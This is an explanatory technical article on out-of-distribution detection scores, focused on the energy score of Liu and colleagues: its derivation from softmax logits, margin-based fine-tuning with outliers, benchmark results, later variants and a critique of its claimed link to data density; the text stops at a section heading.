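# Energy-based out-of-distribution scores, from softmax classifiers to contrastively trained embedding models

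## What is an out-of-distribution score, and how is it judged?

Out-of-distribution (OOD) detection is the problem of recognizing inputs that differ in kind from those a machine-learning model learned from or is meant to handle. The usual tool is an OOD score, a single number computed for each input. A higher score commonly marks a more familiar (in-distribution) input. If the score is above a chosen threshold, the system answers normally; if it is below, the system rejects the input or hands it to a person. The energy score is one of several OOD scores, some older and some newer. *Energy-based Out-of-distribution Detection* (Liu, Owens and colleagues, 2020) proposed it for image classifiers as a replacement for the classifier's own confidence, and later researchers applied it to models that compare inputs by similarity.

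### A classifier that cannot abstain

CIFAR-10 is a standard collection of small colour photographs in ten classes, among them birds, ships and trucks. Suppose a network trained on it receives a photograph of a house number. None of the ten classes fits. The network nevertheless outputs ten raw numbers, the logits, written f_i(x) for class i and input x, and the softmax function turns these into probabilities:

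p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / sum_j exp(f_j(x))

The ten probabilities add up to one whatever the picture shows, and there is no option for "none of these", so one of the ten classes always gets the highest probability. Salehi, Mirzaei and colleagues (2021), in *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection*, trace this problem to the "closed-set assumption" that test data come from the same distribution as the training data.

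A softmax classifier with ten classes can put nearly all the probability on one class even when an image belongs to none of them, instead of about 10% on each. In an example from Liu and colleagues, the top class received a probability of 0.99 for a house number, against 1.0 for a genuine CIFAR-10 image. Part of the reason is the exponential in the formula, which gives a logit 94% of the probability if it leads nine equal others by 5. Hendrycks and Gimpel (2016), in *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks*, fed random noise to a classifier of handwritten digits and got an average confidence of 91%.

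### Scores computed from the class outputs

Hendrycks and Gimpel nevertheless proposed that same confidence as an OOD score:

softmax confidence = max_i p_i(x)

A score only has to put inputs in the right order, so it can be useful without being a believable probability. In the noise experiment, a real digit outscored a noise image in about 90% of random pairings, even though 91% confidence is far too high for noise.

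The entropy score uses the whole set of probabilities instead of the largest one. Entropy measures how widely the probabilities spread, and its negative gives a score that is higher for familiar inputs:

entropy score = sum_i p_i(x) log p_i(x)

Negative entropy reaches its maximum of zero when one class has all the probability, and its minimum of −log K when all K classes are equally likely. Hendrycks and Gimpel also tried the divergence of the probabilities from a uniform distribution, which equals negative entropy plus log K. Its detection results closely tracked those of softmax confidence.

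Both scores inherit a blind spot from softmax. Adding the same amount to every logit leaves the probabilities unchanged, so the logits (12, 2, 2) and (10, 0, 0) produce identical confidence and identical entropy. Whatever information the overall level of the logits carried is gone. The maximum logit score keeps it by skipping the softmax step:

maximum logit = max_i f_i(x)

Hendrycks, Basart and colleagues (2019), in *Scaling Out-of-Distribution Detection for Real-World Settings*, argued for this score because low confidence can reflect an ambiguous image rather than an unfamiliar one, a problem that gets worse as the number of classes grows. ImageNet, a much larger image collection, has 1,000 classes in its usual version, and several of them look very much alike. A classifier may split its probability between two breeds of dog, giving low confidence to an ordinary photograph because the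 exact breed is hard to tell.

A toy example with three classes (husky, malamute and teapot) shows the difference. Suppose a photograph of a husky gets the logits (10, 10, 0) and a photograph of an unknown object gets (3, 0, 0). Softmax confidence is 0.50 for the husky and 0.91 for the unknown object, so it ranks them the wrong way round, as does the entropy score (−0.69 against −0.37). The maximum logit ranks them correctly (10 against 3), but only because the example gives the unknown object small logits. The energy score, which combines all the raw logits, also depends on unknown objects getting small logits, and whether they do in real networks is an empirical question.

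### Scores computed from embeddings

A network turns its input into a vector, typically of several hundred numbers, before it produces logits. This vector is the input's embedding, written h(x) below. Distance scores measure how far a new input's embedding is from the embeddings of training data, without using the logits.

Lee, Lee and colleagues (2018), in *A Simple Unified Framework for Detecting Out-of-Distribution Samples and Adversarial Attacks*, used the Mahalanobis distance. They computed the mean embedding m_c of each class c, and one covariance matrix C, shared by all classes, that records how widely the training embeddings scatter around their class means in each direction. The score is the negative squared distance to the closest class:

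Mahalanobis score = max_c [ −(h(x) − m_c)ᵀ C⁻¹ (h(x) − m_c) ]

The inverse matrix C⁻¹ gives less weight to deviations in directions where the training data vary widely and more weight where they vary little. The method treats each class as a bell-shaped (Gaussian) cloud. Lee and colleagues had a theoretical reason to expect this, because if the classes are Gaussian with a shared covariance, their class probabilities take exactly the softmax form. But softmax probabilities don't imply Gaussian classes, and Sun, Ming and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Nearest Neighbors*, ran a statistical test on real embeddings and rejected the Gaussian shape for every class.

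Their own score makes no assumption about shape. They scale every embedding to length one, writing z(x) = h(x)/‖h(x)‖, and look up the k-th nearest training embedding, z_(k):

k-nearest-neighbour score = −‖z(x) − z_(k)‖

Sun and colleagues used k = 50 for CIFAR-10 and k = 200 for CIFAR-100, a related dataset with 100 classes. A larger k makes the score less sensitive to a single stray training image nearby.

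Embeddings scaled to length one differ only in direction. The standard measure of how closely two directions agree is cosine similarity, cos(u, v) = u·v / (‖u‖ ‖v‖), which is 1 for vectors that point the same way and 0 for vectors at right angles. For vectors of length one, the squared distance equals 2 − 2 cos(u, v), so ranking neighbours by smallest distance gives the same order as ranking them by highest similarity.

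### Contrastive training, where similarities replace logits

Some models are trained without fixed classes. They learn from pairs, such as two crops of the same photograph or a photograph and its caption. A contrastive loss pulls the embeddings of a matching pair together and pushes those of other pairs apart. The most common contrastive loss is InfoNCE, introduced in *Representation Learning with Contrastive Predictive Coding* (van den Oord, Li and Vinyals, 2018). It trains the model to identify an embedding's match among many non-matches.

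Their original formula had no temperature. He, Fan and colleagues (2019), in *Momentum Contrast for Unsupervised Visual Representation Learning*, wrote the loss in the form that became familiar. For a query embedding q, its match k_0 and K non-matches k_1 to k_K, with all vectors at length one, it is

L = −log [ exp(cos(q, k_0)/τ) / sum_j exp(cos(q, k_j)/τ) ]

where j runs from 0 to K. The fraction is a softmax. As He and colleagues point out, this is the ordinary loss of a classifier with K + 1 classes, except that the "classes" are other examples and change from step to step.

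The training temperature is τ. Cosine similarities only range from −1 to 1, so their exponentials differ little unless the similarities are first divided by a small τ. He et al. set τ to 0.07, which gives a match with similarity 0.8 about 73 times the weight of a non-match with similarity 0.5. With τ at 1, the ratio would be 1.35.

Neither the scaling to length one nor the temperature is cosmetic. In the experiments of *A Simple Framework for Contrastive Learning of Visual Representations* (2020), leaving out the scaling made the network better at the matching task itself, and yet its embeddings were worse for subsequent classification. (That paper's name for its loss is NT-Xent. According to *Temperature-Free Loss Function for Contrastive Learning* (2025), most researchers now simply say InfoNCE when they mean this version.)

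A contrastive model can still act as a classifier. The best-known example is CLIP, which OpenAI trained to match images with captions (*Learning Transferable Visual Models From Natural Language Supervision*, 2021). The user lists some class names, and CLIP's text encoder embeds each one to produce a prototype, or reference vector, for that class. The logit of a class is 100 times the cosine similarity between the image embedding and the class's prototype (*Enabling Calibration In The Zero-Shot Inference of Large Vision-Language Models*, 2023), which is the same as dividing the similarity by a temperature of 0.01. Softmax then turns these logits into probabilities as before, and any score that takes logits can use them too.

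### Setting the threshold

Turning a score into a decision requires a threshold. Nobody can collect a representative sample of everything a model might not know, so the usual method uses only in-distribution data and sets the threshold so that 95% of a set of familiar inputs pass. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) describes this method for nearest-neighbour distances. With 1,000 reference images and a tolerated error rate of 5%, the threshold is the 950th smallest distance. Any new input with a larger distance counts as OOD.

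This sets the rate at which the system wrongly rejects familiar inputs to about 5%, provided that future familiar inputs resemble the reference set. It does not determine how many unfamiliar inputs the system will wrongly accept.

FPR95 is the share of OOD inputs that the system accepts when the threshold lets 95% of in-distribution inputs pass, so lower is better. FPR stands for "false positive rate". Here "positive" means in-distribution, so a false positive is an OOD input that the system fails to detect. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, does not depend on a threshold. It equals the probability that a random in-distribution input scores higher than a random OOD input, so random guessing gets 50% and perfect separation gets 100%.

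Two imaginary detectors each score the same ten images, five familiar and five unfamiliar, by ranking them from 1 to 10.

| Detector | Familiar images | Unfamiliar images | FPR95 | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 10, 9, 8, 7, 3 | 6, 5, 4, 2, 1 | 60% | 88% |
| B | 9, 7, 6, 5, 4 | 10, 8, 3, 2, 1 | 40% | 64% |

With only five familiar images, letting at least 95% pass means letting all five pass, so the threshold is the lowest familiar score. For detector A, the threshold is 3, and three of the five unfamiliar images score above it (6, 5 and 4), so 60% of them pass. For detector B, the threshold is 4, and two of the five unfamiliar images pass, which is 40%.

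AUROC is the share of pairs of one familiar and one unfamiliar image in which the familiar image scores higher. Here there are 25 such pairs. In detector A, the top four familiar images each outscore all five unfamiliar ones, and the familiar image that scores 3 outscores two, so the detector ranks 22 of 25 pairs correctly, or 88%. In detector B, the familiar image that scores 9 outscores four unfamiliar images, and the other four familiar images outscore three each, which gives 16 of 25, or 64%.

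So B is better by FPR95 and A is better by AUROC. A single low-scoring familiar image lowers A's threshold and greatly worsens its FPR95, but has little effect on the pairwise count. B places two unfamiliar images near the very top, but FPR95 counts them the same as if they had barely cleared the threshold. The two metrics can also rank real detectors differently. When Liu and colleagues tested a CIFAR-10 classifier on pictures of textures, switching from softmax confidence to the energy score improved FPR95 from 59.3% to 52.8% but worsened AUROC from 88.5% to 85.2%.

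Plain accuracy would be a poor substitute for either measure because, as Hendrycks and Gimpel note, a detector that accepts everything is nearly always right when unfamiliar inputs are rare. Rarity also limits how useful a good FPR95 is in practice. Suppose 100 of 10,000 inputs are unfamiliar and a detector has an FPR95 of 40%. It catches 60 of the unfamiliar inputs but also rejects 5% of the 9,900 familiar ones, or 495, so roughly nine in ten rejections are false alarms.

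### What counts as unfamiliar

All these figures depend heavily on which unfamiliar inputs the tester picked. *OpenOOD* (2022), a widely used benchmark, divides such inputs into near-OOD and far-OOD. Near-OOD images show new classes but otherwise resemble the training images, as CIFAR-100 photographs do for a CIFAR-10 classifier. Far-OOD images also differ plainly in style or domain. For ImageNet classifiers, *Likelihood-Aware Semantic Alignment for Full-Spectrum Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2023) lists two near-OOD sets, SSB-hard and NINCO, and three far-OOD sets, iNaturalist, Textures and OpenImage-O.

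The border between near and far OOD data is partly a judgement call. *Understanding the properties and limitations of contrastive learning for Out-of-Distribution detection* (2022) instead measures the average probability that a group of classifiers gives to each known class when shown the OOD data. The more the classifiers confuse the OOD data with known classes, the nearer it is. Some pairs of datasets still straddle the cut-off and get both labels.

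An image can also show a known class in an unfamiliar form, such as a drawing of a dog when the training set held only photographs. The standard test protocol leaves such images out. *OpenOOD v1.5* (2023) adds a "full-spectrum" setting that includes them and counts them as in-distribution, so a detector that rejects the drawing makes an error. Every current method performed considerably worse in this setting, which suggests that many scores respond to changes in style as well as changes in class.

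For CLIP and similar models, the word "distribution" is a little misleading. CLIP was trained on 400 million image-caption pairs, which must have included nearly every everyday object. *Delving into Out-of-Distribution Detection with Vision-Language Representations* (Ming, Cai and colleagues, 2022) therefore defines an image as OOD if it belongs to none of the classes on the user's list, whatever the model saw in training. Like the CIFAR-10 classifier, CLIP cannot abstain, so it may label a tree as a bird if the list includes birds but not trees. One of the paper's harder tests uses a list that includes dogs and then presents wolves, which CLIP has very probably seen many times in training. If the user adds "wolf" to the list, the same photograph becomes in-distribution without any change to the network.

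## How is an energy score computed from a softmax classifier?

At the usual temperature of 1, the energy score is the logarithm of the denominator in the softmax formula:

energy score = log sum_i exp(f_i(x))

Computing the energy score requires only the logits and one line of code. It doesn't change the classifier's weights, so the classifier's accuracy stays the same. The term "energy" and the derivation of the score both come from an older framework for machine learning.

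### From the energy of a label to the free energy of an input

*A Tutorial on Energy-Based Learning* (LeCun, Chopra and colleagues, 2006) describes a model as a function that assigns an energy E(x, y) to every pairing of an input x with a possible answer y. Low energy means that x and y fit together well. To classify a photograph, the model computes the energy of the photograph paired with each label, such as "bird" or "ship", and outputs the label with the lowest energy. Energies have arbitrary units and need not add up to a fixed total, because the answer depends only on which energy is lowest.

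The tutorial lists detection as a separate use. A face detector compares the energy of the label "face" with a threshold, so training must make that energy rise as an image looks less like a face. OOD detection also needs energies that are comparable across images, which ranking the labels correctly within each image does not guarantee.

To turn energies into probabilities, LeCun and colleagues use the Gibbs distribution from statistical physics, where T is the temperature:

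p(y | x) = exp(−E(x, y)/T) / sum_i exp(−E(x, i)/T)

At T = 1 this is the softmax formula, provided that the energy of a pairing is the negative logit:

E(x, y) = −f_y(x)

A logit of 8 for "ship" is an energy of −8. Softmax ignores a constant added to every logit, so the class probabilities determine the energies only up to one free constant per image. Grathwohl, Duvenaud and colleagues (2019), in *Your Classifier Is Secretly an Energy Based Model*, pointed out that ordinary classifiers make no use of this constant. They kept the logits exactly as the network outputs them, so two images with identical class probabilities can have different energies.

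That quantity is the free energy. It is the energy a single label would need in order to carry the same exponential weight as all the actual labels together:

exp(−E(x)/T) = sum_i exp(−E(x, i)/T)

Taking logarithms and putting in the logits gives

E(x) = −T log sum_i exp(f_i(x)/T)

The energy score is −E(x), which is higher for familiar inputs. The sign often causes confusion. LeCun and colleagues write the free energy with a plus sign in one part of their tutorial and a minus sign in another. Liu and colleagues often call E(x) itself the energy score, although their detector compares −E(x) with its threshold.

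Grathwohl and colleagues used the formula to train networks that could generate images as well as classify them. Training took about 36 hours per model on one GPU, and the networks reached 92.9% accuracy on CIFAR-10, compared with 95.8% for a standard network. Liu and colleagues applied the same formula to ordinary classifiers with no generative training. One reviewer of their paper questioned its novelty because the log density in the earlier work differs from the negative free energy only by a constant, which cannot change a ranking.

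### How far the score can be from the largest logit

The energy score at T = 1 splits into two parts:

energy score = f_max(x) + log sum_i exp(f_i(x) − f_max(x))

where f_max(x) is the largest logit. Software computes the score in this form because exp(1000) is too large for a computer's ordinary number format, while exp(0) is harmless. The formula also shows how little room there is between the energy score and the maximum logit score. The second part is near zero when one logit towers over the others, and it reaches its maximum of log K when all K logits are equal. For ten classes that maximum is 2.3.

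The husky photograph with logits (10, 10, 0) therefore scores 10.7, which is its largest logit plus log 2 because two logits tie. The unknown object with logits (3, 0, 0) scores 3.1. Energy ranks the two correctly for the same reason the maximum logit did.

With many classes, the second part can matter more. If a classifier with 1,000 classes outputs 0 for every class, the energy score is 6.9. If it outputs 6 for one class and −5 for the other 999, the score is 6.0, even though the largest logit is much higher. A threshold chosen for one classifier can't be reused for another.

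### The identities with softmax confidence and entropy

The logarithm of a softmax probability at T = 1 is the logit minus the log of the denominator, so

log p_i(x) = f_i(x) + E(x)

For the most probable class this becomes

log softmax confidence = f_max(x) + E(x)

The log of softmax confidence equals the free energy E(x) plus the largest logit f_max(x). Liu and colleagues derived this identity to explain why confidence is a poor OOD score. Familiar images tend to have a higher f_max(x) and a lower E(x) than unfamiliar ones. Either quantity could help separate the two groups, but the differences largely cancel when the quantities are added.

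Rearranging the identity gives energy score = f_max(x) − log softmax confidence. Oddly, if two images have the same largest logit, the one with the less confident prediction gets the higher energy score. Any advantage energy has over confidence must therefore come from the size of the logits, not from correcting the confidence.

Entropy follows from the same starting point. Write H(x) for the entropy of the class probabilities:

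H(x) = −sum_i p_i(x) log p_i(x)

= −sum_i p_i(x) [f_i(x) + E(x)]

= sum_i p_i(x) E(x, i) − E(x)

The last step holds because the probabilities add up to one. Entropy is the average energy of the labels, weighted by their probabilities, minus the free energy. This is the physics relation F = U − TS with the temperature T set to 1, where F is the free energy, U the average energy and S the entropy.

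The entropy score, −H(x), equals E(x) plus the probability-weighted average of the logits. Log confidence equals E(x) plus the largest logit. Adding a constant to every logit therefore leaves both scores unchanged but raises the energy score by that constant.

### Two pairs of logits

Four imaginary outputs from a three-class classifier show the difference.

| Logits | Softmax confidence | Entropy H | Energy score |
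|---|---|---|---|
| (10, 2, 1) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 10.0 |
| (5, −3, −4) | 0.9995 | 0.004 | 5.0 |
| (5, 5, 5) | 0.33 | 1.10 | 6.1 |
| (6.1, −5, −5) | 0.99997 | 0.0004 | 6.1 |

Subtracting 5 from each of the logits (10, 2, 1) gives (5, −3, −4), which changes the energy score by 5 but leaves the softmax probabilities the same. If unfamiliar images typically produce logits that are lower but have the same differences between them, the energy score will distinguish these images from familiar ones, while softmax confidence will not.

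The outputs (5, 5, 5) and (6.1, −5, −5) show the opposite pattern, with energy scores that agree to two decimal places but very different entropies. Entropy is at its maximum for (5, 5, 5) and almost zero for (6.1, −5, −5). Having three equal logits adds log 3, or 1.10, to the largest logit of 5, which makes up for its being lower than 6.1. The entropy identity gives the same 1.10 for (5, 5, 5), as the expected energy of −5 minus the free energy of −6.1.

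Whether these two outputs should be treated alike depends on the images that produced them. An ordinary photograph that could show any of three similar dog breeds should pass, and it does pass under the energy score. But if (5, 5, 5) came from an object that vaguely resembles all three classes, the even spread would be a useful warning that the energy score doesn't capture.

Liu and colleagues give a real example that resembles the first two rows of the table. Their classifier gave a CIFAR-10 photograph a confidence of 1.0 and an energy score of 11.19, and a house number from the SVHN dataset a confidence of 0.99 and an energy score of 7.11. Because −log 0.99 is only 0.01, the house number's largest logit must have been about 7.10. The gap of 4.08 between the energy scores therefore comes almost entirely from the largest logits, and the maximum logit score would have separated this pair just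 as well.

Liu and colleagues also published histograms over whole datasets. Softmax confidences pile up close to 1 for familiar and unfamiliar images alike, while energy scores form smooth humps. The smoothness makes the histograms easier to read but adds little information, since taking the logarithm of confidence would also spread out the pile without changing the order of any two images. The energy score is useful because it depends on the level of the logits, which changes how images are ranked.

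### What ordinary training does to the energy score

Nothing so far explains why familiar images should have larger logits. Classifiers usually learn by minimizing the cross-entropy loss, which is −log p_y(x) for the correct label y. In terms of energies,

loss = E(x, y) − E(x)

LeCun and colleagues note that shifting all the energies for an image by the same amount does not change this loss. Training therefore never directly rewards a high energy score.

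Liu and colleagues argue that softmax training indirectly raises the energy score of training examples. Each training step lowers the energy of the correct label and raises the energy of each wrong label in proportion to that label's probability. If the logits are (2, 0, 0) and the first class is correct, the probabilities are about 0.79, 0.11 and 0.11. A gradient step of size 1 on the logits changes them to (2.21, −0.11, −0.11). The logits still sum to 2, but the energy score rises from 2.24 to 2.39 because the correct label contributes most of the sum of exponentials.

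A cross-entropy gradient step on an image's logits raises its energy score if the classifier already favours the correct label, but lowers it if the classifier confidently favours a wrong one. A real training step adjusts weights that every image shares, so it may also raise the logits of images the network has never seen. How closely the resulting energies follow the density of the training data is a separate question. The practical problem for the detector is that cross-entropy doesn't control the gap in energy scores between familiar and unfamiliar inputs.

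### Fine-tuning with auxiliary outliers

Liu and colleagues therefore proposed a second, optional use of energy, which is to train the classifier briefly with an extra loss that widens the energy gap between in-distribution and out-of-distribution images. This requires auxiliary outliers, which are unlabelled images that stand in for whatever the system may encounter later. They took theirs from 80 Million Tiny Images, a broad collection scraped from the web, after removing every image that also appears in CIFAR-10 or CIFAR-100.

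The extra loss has two terms:

L_energy = mean over familiar x of [max(0, E(x) − m_in)]² + mean over outliers x of [max(0, m_out − E(x))]²

Each term is a squared hinge, which is zero on one side of a margin and grows quadratically on the other. L_energy penalizes familiar images whose free energy is above the margin m_in and outliers whose free energy is below the margin m_out. Training minimizes the usual cross-entropy on the familiar images plus 0.1 times L_energy.

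For CIFAR-10, the best margins were m_in = −23 and m_out = −5. The penalty is therefore zero for a familiar image with an energy score of at least 23 and for an outlier with a score of at most 5. The CIFAR-10 photograph with an energy score of 11.19 would start with a penalty of (23 − 11.19)², or about 139. If the house number had been one of the training outliers, its penalty would have been (7.11 − 5)², or about 4.5. Judging by these two images, fine-tuning mostly raises the logits of familiar images to about twice their former size.

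The procedure took Liu and colleagues only about six minutes on one GPU, for 10 passes over the training data with 128 familiar images and 256 outliers in each batch.

The 2006 tutorial by LeCun and colleagues describes a similar loss, called "square-square", which adds the squared energy of the correct answer to a squared hinge on the energy of the lowest-energy wrong answer. This loss contrasts two answers to the same input, whereas fine-tuning for OOD detection contrasts two kinds of input. It also pulls the correct answer's energy towards zero, which only makes sense if energies cannot be negative. Free energy has no lower limit, so the fine-tuning loss uses a separate margin, m_in.

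A simpler loss would demand only that familiar energies be lower than outlier energies by some fixed amount m:

max(0, E(x_in) − E(x_out) + m)

Liu and colleagues tried this and found that the difference stabilized while the energies kept drifting. They reported that using two separate margins made training steadier. One reviewer thought the second margin was redundant and was not convinced by their reply, but would accept it if it consistently helped preserve classification accuracy.

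### The margins printed in the paper

The settings in the main text produce a loss that has almost no effect. The text lists −3, −5 and −7 as the candidate values for m_in, and −15, −19, −23 and −27 for m_out. With m_in = −5 and m_out = −23, for example, the loss penalizes familiar images only if their energy is above −5, and outliers only if theirs is below −23. It penalizes neither kind of image between those limits. The CIFAR-10 photograph at −11.19 and the house number at −7.11 both fall in that range, so the loss would not push their energies apart.

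The two names are almost certainly swapped. The supplement to Liu and colleagues' paper gives the best m_in as −23 for CIFAR-10 and −27 for CIFAR-100, and the best m_out as −5 for both. A plot there labels its three curves m_out = −3, −5 and −7. The main text also describes the penalized energies as lying in the interval from m_in to m_out, which only exists if m_in is the lower number.

The README for Liu and colleagues' released code lists commands and results but no margins. The OOD detection library pytorch-ood includes an independent implementation, *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.energy*, in which both hinge terms have the direction given by the formula. Both margins default to −1, which enforces no gap, so users have to supply their own values.

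The exact values of m_in and m_out seem to matter less than their order. Liu and colleagues found that results varied little with m_out in the range they tried, but an extremely low m_in required such large logits that optimization became difficult and detection got worse.

### Results against Outlier Exposure

The main competing method was Outlier Exposure, an earlier approach by Hendrycks, Mazeika and Dietterich that also fine-tunes a classifier on auxiliary outliers. It trains the network to give every class the same probability when the input is an outlier.

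The Outlier Exposure loss is minimized by any set of equal logits, whether (0, 0, 0) or (20, 20, 20), because it doesn't constrain their level. The energy loss constrains the level but not the differences between logits. For example, an outlier with logits (4, −5, −5) has an energy score of 4.0 and incurs no penalty when m_out is −5, yet its softmax confidence is 0.9998. A network can therefore still give outliers very high softmax confidence after energy fine-tuning, so this confidence is no safer to rely on than before.

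Liu and colleagues fine-tuned the same network architecture with both methods, using the same outliers, learning rate and batch sizes. The FPR95 and AUROC values below are averages over six unfamiliar test datasets.

| Training images | Method | FPR95 | AUROC | Classification error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | Outlier Exposure | 8.53% | 98.30% | 5.32% |
| CIFAR-10 | Energy fine-tuning | 3.32% | 98.92% | 4.87% |
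| CIFAR-100 | Outlier Exposure | 58.10% | 85.19% | 24.30% |
| CIFAR-100 | Energy fine-tuning | 47.55% | 88.46% | 24.58% |

Fine-tuning hardly hurt classification accuracy. The error on CIFAR-10 fell from 5.16% to 4.87% according to the paper's table, or 4.98% according to its text. The error on CIFAR-100 was 24.04% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning also improved the detection of near-OOD images. With CIFAR-100 images as the OOD data for a CIFAR-10 classifier, the energy score's AUROC rose from 87% to 94%.

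For CIFAR-100, energy fine-tuning's improvement over Outlier Exposure varied widely by dataset. On house numbers, FPR95 was 37 points lower, at 28.97% compared with 65.91%. On each of the other five datasets, it was between 4 and 7 points lower. Without house numbers, the average improvement would shrink from 10.55 points to about 5.3.

The Mahalanobis distance did much better than energy fine-tuning on three of the six datasets: textures and two sets of scene photographs. On one of the scene sets, resized images from LSUN, its FPR95 was 21.23%, compared with 64.83% for energy fine-tuning. So fine-tuning on a broad collection of outliers doesn't teach a network to detect every kind of outlier well. One reviewer of Liu and colleagues' paper had raised this concern, asking whether training on one source of outliers helps with another. Fine-tuning did improve on the same network's original energy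 score on all six datasets, but only modestly on some.

The size of the gain is uncertain for two further reasons. Liu and colleagues fine-tuned each model once, with a single random seed, so their averages over ten random batches of test images don't capture variation between training runs. They also changed both the training loss and the score (their README labels the Outlier Exposure result "Softmax score with fine-tune"), so the comparison doesn't separate the benefit of the hinge terms from the benefit of using energy as the score afterwards.

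### Later changes to energy fine-tuning

*Energy-bounded Learning for Robust Models of Code* (2021) applied the same loss, with its two squared hinges and an auxiliary set of outliers, to models of source code. Other researchers tried to avoid using an outlier set, which can be hard to collect in fields such as medical imaging.

*Normalizing Flow based Feature Synthesis for Outlier-Aware Object Detection* (2023) generates synthetic outliers in the network's feature space using a normalizing flow, a generative model that can also compute probability densities. The paper also replaces the hinge terms and their margins with a small classifier that learns to distinguish real from synthetic features by their energies. The classifier's ordinary loss pushes the two sets of energies apart. The paper's formula for the free energy also gives each class a learned weight to compensate for unequal numbers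 of examples per class.

*Revisiting Energy-Based Model for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Wu, Ye and colleagues, 2024) makes its outliers from the training images by rotating them, shuffling their parts, blanking out patches, blurring them, adding noise or filtering out everything but edges. Wu and colleagues also object to the theory behind the fixed margins. At T = 1, the probability density of an input is p(x) = exp(−E(x))/Z, where Z is the integral of exp(−E(x)) over all possible inputs. Z is constant for a finished network, so leaving it out doesn't change the ranking of inputs. During fine-tuning, however, Z changes with the network, so a familiar image can get a lower energy without becoming more probable if Z grows at the same time. Wu and colleagues estimated Z from benchmark images and found that it fluctuated considerably during fine-tuning. A reviewer of Liu and colleagues'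 paper had raised much the same issue in 2020, and guessed that the squared penalties limited the problem by keeping the energies within bounds.

The new loss depends only on the difference between two energies, so that Z cancels:

loss = −log σ( [E(x_t) − E(x_in)] / β )

Here x_t is a transformed image, β sets the scale, and σ(z) = 1/(1 + exp(−z)). When the two energies are equal the loss is 0.69, and it approaches zero as the transformed image's energy rises above the familiar one's. (The paper prints the formula without its minus sign, which would reward the opposite.)

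This is close to the difference loss that Liu and colleagues had abandoned because the energies drifted. Drift would hurt detection if each image's energy drifted independently, but Wu and colleagues pair each familiar image with a transformed copy of a different image, chosen at random. To keep the loss low across all such pairs, the familiar energies as a group must stay below the transformed ones. The energies can still all shift together, but this doesn't affect detection because the threshold is set after training.

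Wu and colleagues compared the two losses on the same kinds of transformed images. On CIFAR-10 the choice made almost no difference: average FPR95 was 15.61% with the margins and 15.33% with the difference. On CIFAR-100 it fell from 49.78% to 39.25%, and AUROC rose from 83.32% to 88.03%. Part of that improvement may be due to the particular margins, −25 and −7, which are close to those that suited web images as outliers and may suit rotated or blurred training images less well. (The figures are not comparable with those of Liu and colleagues, who used another network, real outlier images and a different selection of test sets.)

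Transformed images, such as rotated or blurred ones, were also apparently a poor substitute for new classes in one near-OOD test, which used CIFAR-10 photographs of animals and vehicles as the unfamiliar images for a CIFAR-100 classifier. The plain energy score had an FPR95 of 59.21% before fine-tuning. Fine-tuning with margins raised it to 63.35%, and fine-tuning with the difference loss raised it to 69.94%.

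SCONE handles images of familiar classes in an unfamiliar style. According to pytorch-ood's *Source code for pytorch_ood.loss.scone*, it places a margin between in-distribution and OOD energies, and these images are meant to fall between the two. It also replaces fixed penalty weights with two constraints, one on false alarms and one that ties the classification loss to that of the original network. Adjustable multipliers increase the penalty for violating a constraint during training.

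The classifier's last layer also limits energy fine-tuning. This layer computes the logits by multiplying the embedding h(x) by a matrix W and adding a fixed vector. If the embedding has 512 numbers and there are ten classes, it can move in at least 502 independent directions without changing any logit. These directions span the null space of W. *FEVER-OOD* (2025) points out that if an unfamiliar image's embedding differs from a familiar one only along these directions, both images have the same free energy. They also have the same value for every other score computed from the logits, though a distance score can still detect the difference. The paper uses embeddings with fewer dimensions and adds a training term that enlarges the smallest singular value of W, so that movement outside the null space changes the logits more. On CIFAR-10, this lowered FPR95 from 33.66% for the baseline model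 to 28.22% and raised AUROC from 92.15% to 94.78%.

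## Does a low energy mean that the input is probable?

One natural OOD score is the probability density of the training data, which is high where training images are common and low where they are rare or absent. Liu and colleagues justified the energy score by arguing that it follows this density. Nothing guarantees this for an ordinary classifier, and it is doubtful that following the density would make the score a better detector.

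### Training a classifier to be a density

Any function that gives each image a number can define a density over images: take the exponential of the number, then divide by the total over all possible images. Grathwohl and colleagues did this with a classifier's logits. They defined the joint density of an image and a label as

p(x, y) = exp(f_y(x)) / Z

where Z is the total over all labels and all possible images. Summing over the labels gives the density of the image alone, p(x) = exp(−E(x)) / Z, whose logarithm is the energy score minus the constant log Z.

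These equations hold for any network, including one with random weights, whose density would have nothing to do with photographs. Grathwohl and colleagues therefore trained the network to make the density fit the data, and called the result a joint energy-based model, or JEM. The log of the joint density splits into log p(x) + log p(y | x). Ordinary cross-entropy takes care of the second term. For the first, the gradient with respect to the weights is

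gradient of log p(x) = average gradient of E(x′) − gradient of E(x)

where the average runs over images x′ drawn from the model's own density. Each training step lowers the energy of a real image and raises the energy of images that the model generates. Without the generated images, the network could simply lower the energy of everything.

Generating the samples takes the most computation. The procedure starts from random noise or one of 10,000 stored samples and changes the pixels in 20 steps towards lower energy, adding a little noise each time. Each step takes about as much computation as a normal training step. Training also regularly diverged, so Grathwohl and colleagues had to restart runs with a lower learning rate or more regularization. Since they couldn't compute Z, they had no direct way to measure how well the density fitted the data.

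### Two versions of the same paper

The November 2020 version of Liu and colleagues' paper applied the density formula to ordinary classifiers, with no generative training. It derived

log p(x) = −E(x)/T − log Z

and concluded that the negative free energy is "linearly aligned" with the log likelihood. The algebra is correct, but p(x) here is the density that the formula itself defines, and the training data have a density of their own. The same derivation would work for the average brightness of an image. Exponentiate the brightness, divide by the total, and brightness is perfectly aligned with the log of the resulting density. This says nothing about which images are common in CIFAR-10.

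The April 2021 version replaces this derivation with an argument, based on the gradient of the cross-entropy loss, that training tends to lower the free energy of training images. The paper's claims hardly changed. The abstract still describes energy scores as "theoretically aligned with the probability density of the inputs", and the conclusion calls them "provably aligned", although the paper no longer contains anything that could serve as a proof.

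The later version also justifies not using a generative model on the grounds that earlier research had found such models' density estimates unreliable for OOD detection. A density derived from a classifier's energy would avoid this problem only if it were a better estimate than theirs, and the paper's only reason for thinking it is better is the gradient argument.

*FEVER-OOD*, published in 2025, still uses the older reasoning. It introduces free energy as the negative log of an unnormalized probability, and treats the missing normalizer as the only difference between that probability and the actual density.

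### Cross-entropy cannot fix the energy

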